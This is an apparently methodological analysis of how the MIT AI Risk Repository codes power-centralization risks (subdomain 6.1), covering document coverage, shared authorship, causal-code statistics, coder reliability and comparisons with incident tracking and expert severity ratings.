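*TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, is in the Repository but has no entries in 6.1, so it is not in the table. It was one of four key papers the team used to check that its screening software was finding relevant work. Its entries are in the same four subdomains in both the August 2024 version and the current one: 4.2 (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm), 6.4 (competitive dynamics), 6.5 (governance failure) and 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness).

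Three of these codes make sense given what Slattery and colleagues cite the paper for. Terrorism and the disruption of law enforcement belong with mass harm. Missing safeguards that lead to lab leaks or addictive products are design failures, which fall under 7.3. The paper also compares AI developers to the fossil fuel industry, in that companies pursuing profit let their products cause pollution, misinformation or injustice, and the team used that point to describe competitive dynamics. The long description of 6.5 doesn't cite the paper, so the reason for that code is less clear.

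The harm in the fossil fuel comparison is the damage a company's products do, which can occur without anyone gaining a larger share of power or resources. The comparison is still close to 6.1, because a company usually needs some power to make the public bear that damage.

How the paper is organised probably matters more. Slattery and colleagues cite it as an example of a framework that sorts risks by how, when or why they arise, without dividing them into specific harms. Concentrated power could appear under several headings without having its own. The coder would then classify each heading by its most prominent feature, which will often be something else, such as competition or weak oversight.

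The missing 6.1 code doesn't show that Critch and Russell ignore concentrated power, or that the MIT AI Risk Initiative overlooked their work. The Initiative thanks both of them for feedback. Searching 6.4 and 6.5 as well as 6.1 gives a fuller view of the Repository's material on power.

Other broad documents also have no entries in 6.1. Hagendorff's *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024) has none, although it covers all seven domains and 14 of the 23 subdomains in the August 2024 version, including four of the six socioeconomic and environmental ones. Wirtz, Weyerer and Sturm's 2020 article on AI in public administration has none either, though Wirtz and Weyerer's 2022 article has an entry.

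### Shared authors and repeated material

The three papers by Weidinger and colleagues are closely related. The 2021 and 2022 papers have the same first ten authors, in a different order. The 2022 paper was the template for the Domain Taxonomy, and the coder used descriptions from the other two to help match entries to the taxonomy's headings, so entries from all three were almost certain to fit somewhere. They show that one research group kept access gaps in its framework for three years, which is much weaker evidence of wide concern than if three unrelated groups had raised the problem.

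Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote both the 2022 analysis and, with Woodside, the 2023 overview. The two international reports are successive editions of the same project. For intent, the first edition has one entry coded as unintentional and one coded "Other", while both entries from the 2025 edition are coded "Other". Either the text changed between editions or the coder read it differently. Counting each of these families of related documents once reduces the total from 29 documents to 25.

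Some of the documents also share authors with the Repository. Peter Slattery and Risto Uuk worked on both the Repository and the 2025 taxonomy of systemic risks. Stephen Casper, also a Repository author, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* and to Anwar and colleagues' paper. These three documents supply seven of the 46 listed entries. The declaration of interests in the *Patterns* version lists two authors' jobs at Harmony Intelligence but not this overlap. Nothing suggests that the team favoured its own work, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. Still, the team could easily have had someone else code these documents and reported that it had done so.

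More than a fifth of the entries (10 of 46) come from Google, a company that could itself end up holding the concentrated power. They are drawn from five documents whose first authors worked at Google Research or Google DeepMind: Shelby (one document), Gabriel (one) and Weidinger (three).

Only one of those ten entries is coded as intentional, compared with 14 of the other 36. The most likely explanation is that these documents are mostly about unequal access, which can arise without anyone intending it. Ten entries is also a very small sample, especially since three come from the same family of papers.

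## What the coding says about cause, intent and timing

Slattery and colleagues publish a causal profile of each subdomain, showing how often the coders used each code for entity, intent and timing. In 6.1, they coded most entries as risks caused by people. The entries are split almost evenly between those in which someone expected power to concentrate and those in which no one did, and nearly half don't specify clearly when the risk occurs.

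### Subdomain 6.1 and the whole database

These are the figures from the *Patterns* version.

| Factor | Code | Subdomain 6.1 | Whole database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 69% | 38% |
| Entity | AI | 6% | 42% |
| Entity | Other | 25% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| Intent | Unintentional | 33% | 35% |
| Intent | Other | 31% | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 4% | 13% |
| Timing | Post-deployment | 49% | 62% |
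| Timing | Other | 47% | 25% |

Subdomain 6.1 is almost identical to the database as a whole on intent and differs most on entity. Few of its entries have an AI cause, partly because the Domain Taxonomy puts AI systems that seek power for themselves in subdomain 7.1. In the March 2025 preprint, Slattery and colleagues report that 72% of the entries in 7.1 had an AI cause and that half were intentional. So the coders were willing to treat an AI system as pursuing power on purpose, but they rarely had reason to in 6.1.

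The March 2025 figures also allow a comparison with the rest of the socioeconomic and environmental domain.

| Code | 6.1 Power | 6.2 Inequality and jobs | 6.3 Human effort | 6.4 Competition | 6.5 Governance | 6.6 Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: Human | 72% | 52% | 50% | 68% | 57% | 31% |
| Entity: AI | 4% | 32% | 37% | 11% | 18% | 48% |
| Entity: Other | 23% | 16% | 13% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
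| Intentional | 38% | 41% | 37% | 42% | 4% | 10% |
| Unintentional | 28% | 11% | 20% | 42% | 54% | 69% |
| Intent: Other | 34% | 48% | 43% | 16% | 43% | 19% |
| Pre-deployment | 4% | 11% | 13% | 21% | 41% | 15% |
| Post-deployment | 51% | 77% | 60% | 26% | 27% | 42% |
| Timing: Other | 45% | 11% | 27% | 53% | 32% | 42% |

Subdomain 6.1 had the largest share of human causes in the domain and the smallest share of AI causes. Some of the contrast with 6.2 probably comes from how people write about the two subjects. Authors tend to write that AI will automate jobs, but when they write about monopoly, they usually name the companies. A coder who follows the source's wording will enter "AI" for the first risk and "Human" for the second, even if managers make the decision in both cases.

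Only three subdomains in the database had a larger share of human causes than 6.1: security attacks (2.2), weapons and cyberattacks (4.2), and fraud (4.3). But 73% to 85% of the entries in those three were coded as intentional, compared with 38% in 6.1. The coding of power concentration therefore resembles that of deliberate misuse on who causes the risk, but much less on whether they expected the result.

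### How many entries the percentages describe

The causal profile doesn't give the number of entries for 6.1, but a total of 51 would reproduce all nine percentages for entity, intent and timing. For example, 18 intentional entries, 17 unintentional and 16 "Other" come to 35%, 33% and 31%. If that is the total, each entry is worth about two percentage points. Anyone can get an exact count by filtering the project's public spreadsheet by subdomain.

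The same method gives 25 entries for August 2024 and 47 for March 2025.

| Code | August 2024 | March 2025 | *Patterns* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated entries | 25 | 47 | 51 |
| Entity: Human | 92% (23) | 72% (34) | 69% (35) |
| Entity: AI | 0% (0) | 4% (2) | 6% (3) |
| Entity: Other | 8% (2) | 23% (11) | 25% (13) |
| Intentional | 48% (12) | 38% (18) | 35% (18) |
| Unintentional | 24% (6) | 28% (13) | 33% (17) |
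| Intent: Other | 28% (7) | 34% (16) | 31% (16) |
| Pre-deployment | 4% (1) | 4% (2) | 4% (2) |
| Post-deployment | 68% (17) | 51% (24) | 49% (25) |
| Timing: Other | 28% (7) | 45% (21) | 47% (24) |

The third-party list on PromptRiskDB provides a check on these estimates. The estimates imply that 6.1 has gained 26 entries since August 2024, of which 6 are coded as intentional, 11 as unintentional and 9 as "Other". The list also has 26 entries from documents added since then, with the same split. The timing codes match too, with 1 entry before deployment, 8 after it and 17 "Other". Such a close match would be very unlikely if the estimates were badly wrong.

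The 51 entries are only those with causal codes. The published share for subdomain 6.1 is a rounded 4% of the 1,506 entries with domain codes, which implies at least 53 entries, so a few probably have a domain code but no causal codes.

### What changed after 2024

In August 2024, the coders attributed 23 of the 25 entries to humans. Of the 26 entries added since, they attributed 12 to humans, 3 to AI and 11 to "Other". The share of all entries coded as intentional fell from 48% to 35%, although the number rose from 12 to 18.

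The older entries appear to have kept their intent and timing codes, since the new documents account for the whole change in those two factors. The wider definition of "Other" in the *Patterns* version can't explain much of the shift in entity codes, because most of that shift had happened by March 2025, under the old wording.

Two explanations remain. Many of the later additions are broad reports on general-purpose AI, which may describe power concentration as something that happens to an economy without saying who causes it. Or the coders may have become more cautious about naming a cause that a source doesn't state. It would help to separate the two if the later coders recoded the early entries, but nobody has published such a recoding.

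The four entries added between March 2025 and the *Patterns* version are all coded as unintentional. According to PromptRiskDB's list, one comes from Anwar and colleagues' paper on large language models, one from Perlo and colleagues' paper on embodied AI, and two from the framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. These additions cut the lead of "intentional" over "unintentional" from five entries to one.

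### Seeking power or ending up with it

Every intentional entry in 6.1 has a human cause. Human-caused entries make up 69% of the subdomain and intentional entries make up 35%, so about half of the human-caused entries are intentional. Across the whole database, that share is closer to 60%.

Some sources describe people who deliberately use AI to gain power, such as a government that tracks its opponents. Others describe how costs and markets concentrate power as a by-product of companies trying to sell a product. A law against abuse of power might stop the government, but it would do little about a market where power becomes concentrated without abuse.

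The intent code does not reliably show which kind of account a source gives, though, because the definition of 6.1 contains two outcomes and the coder can enter only one intent. A company may expect to dominate its market without expecting inequality to rise as a result. Whether the coder marks that case as intentional depends on which outcome they have in mind.

Subdomain 6.1 now has 18 entries coded as intentional and 17 as unintentional, so it would be a mistake to call power concentration "mostly intentional". Slattery and colleagues wrote in the preprint that sources most commonly presented it as intentional. That was a fair summary in August 2024, when intentional entries outnumbered unintentional ones by two to one. It is still literally true, but recoding one doubtful entry could make it false.

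Clarke and Whittlestone's monopoly entry has such a code. Changing it from "intentional" to "Other" would leave 17 entries under each of the three codes. Moving the three entries from Weidinger and colleagues' papers to "intentional" would instead give that code a lead of 21 to 14.

PromptRiskDB has the opposite order, with 17 unintentional entries and 15 intentional, because its list is missing five entries. If the estimates above are right, three of those five are intentional and none is unintentional.

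### Why timing is so often "Other"

Nearly half of the entries in 6.1 have "Other" for timing, almost twice the share in the whole database. The timing codes follow the life of a single AI system, which developers train and then release, but power usually becomes concentrated over many systems and many years. A company buys chips before it trains a model, wins customers after releasing it, and spends the income on chips for the next model while people are still using the first. After its first release, the company is always both preparing for one deployment and operating after another.

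A source that describes this cycle covers both phases, so the coder must enter "Other", the same code used for a source that gives no time at all. A detailed account of a ten-year process can therefore get the same timing code as a one-line warning about monopoly.

Unintentional entries are also more often coded as post-deployment than intentional ones. On PromptRiskDB's list, 11 of the 17 unintentional entries are post-deployment, compared with 5 of the 15 intentional ones. Counting the missing entries would raise the second figure to seven or eight out of 18, still a smaller share. Many of the unintentional entries concern unequal access to AI, and people discover that they can't afford a product or that it doesn't work in their language only once it exists, whereas deliberate accumulation of power can begin long before then.

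Only two entries are coded as pre-deployment, one from Leech and colleagues' paper and one from Giarmoleo and colleagues' review. That seems low for a risk whose long description begins with the computing power, data and money needed to develop AI. Most likely, authors mention these inputs as the source of the problem but place the harm later, when the owners of the finished systems use their advantage.

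Nine of the 46 listed entries are coded "Other" for both intent and timing, including three of the four from Leech and colleagues. Someone using the codes to decide when to intervene, or against whom, would learn almost nothing from these nine and have to read the original texts.

The entity code has a similar weakness, because "Human" covers both a dictator and the thousands of people who may contribute to a concentrated market, including investors, engineers, customers who prefer the best-known product, and officials who approve mergers. Slattery and colleagues concede that assigning risks to humans or AI is a simplification, since many risks arise from the interaction of the two. For power concentration, interactions among humans are at least as important, and the taxonomy has no code for them.

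### How reliable the codes are

Slattery and colleagues measured agreement when they selected documents. Two reviewers independently screened the same 23 records at the start and agreed on 21. One reviewer later assessed the full texts, and a second person checked 10% of them and agreed on every one. The team reports no agreement figure for the causal codes, because each entry had a single coder.

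The MIT AI Risk Repository team acknowledges that extracting and coding the risks in duplicate would have reduced bias and error. The team also acknowledges that it has not tested whether outsiders can apply the taxonomies consistently, and it recommends testing this.

The coding's main safeguard, the rule against inference, discourages coders from adding their own opinions about who is to blame. It does less to prevent honest disagreement over what a sentence means, and many sentences in 6.1 are short and general.

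If a second coder disagreed about one entry in ten, or roughly five of the 51, the order of the three intent codes could change. "Other" could also move ahead of "post-deployment" for timing, where the two are now one entry apart. Five changes could not close the gap between 35 human causes and 3 AI causes, so the finding about entity is much more reliable than those about intent and timing, at least as a description of what the frameworks contain.

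### Mentions, incidents and severity

The 4% share of entries in 6.1 reflects how much attention the repository's sources give to power centralization, not how likely or severe it is. Two other MIT AI Risk Initiative projects apply the same subdomains, one to reported incidents and one to expert judgement, and power concentration looks very different in each.

Subdomain 6.1 barely appears in incident data. An earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* listed no more than three incidents in any year for the whole socioeconomic and environmental domain, so 6.1 can't have had more. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database, and a language model classifies them. Such a count misses gradual change, and relevant cases can be classified under other subdomains. For example, a report of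 police using face recognition on protesters would probably go under surveillance (4.1), even if it mattered mainly because it helped a government stay in power.

Experts rate power centralization as a severe risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. They estimated how much harm each of the 24 risks would cause by late 2030, first if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and then if they adopted practical safeguards. Without new safeguards, they gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With the safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10%. Three of those were power centralization, inequality and unemployment (6.2) and environmental harm (6.6), which make up half of the subdomains in the socioeconomic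 and environmental domain.

How often a risk is mentioned can be a poor guide to how severe experts consider it. Competitive dynamics accounted for 1% of the Repository's entries in March 2025, but the experts gave it a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest rating. Exposure to toxic content accounted for 8% of the entries but was not among the five risks they rated most severe.

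The expert ratings use one catastrophic level for very different outcomes, which is an especially serious problem for 6.1. The level covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on the scale of "authoritarian lock-in", so an expert who pictured an expensive monopoly and one who pictured a permanent dictatorship might have chosen the same level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent and that lock-in might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths. They also describe the probabilities as a summary of what the experts believe, not as calibrated forecasts. Their executive summary refers to "extreme power centralization", but the survey's definition of 6.1 does not require the concentration to be extreme.
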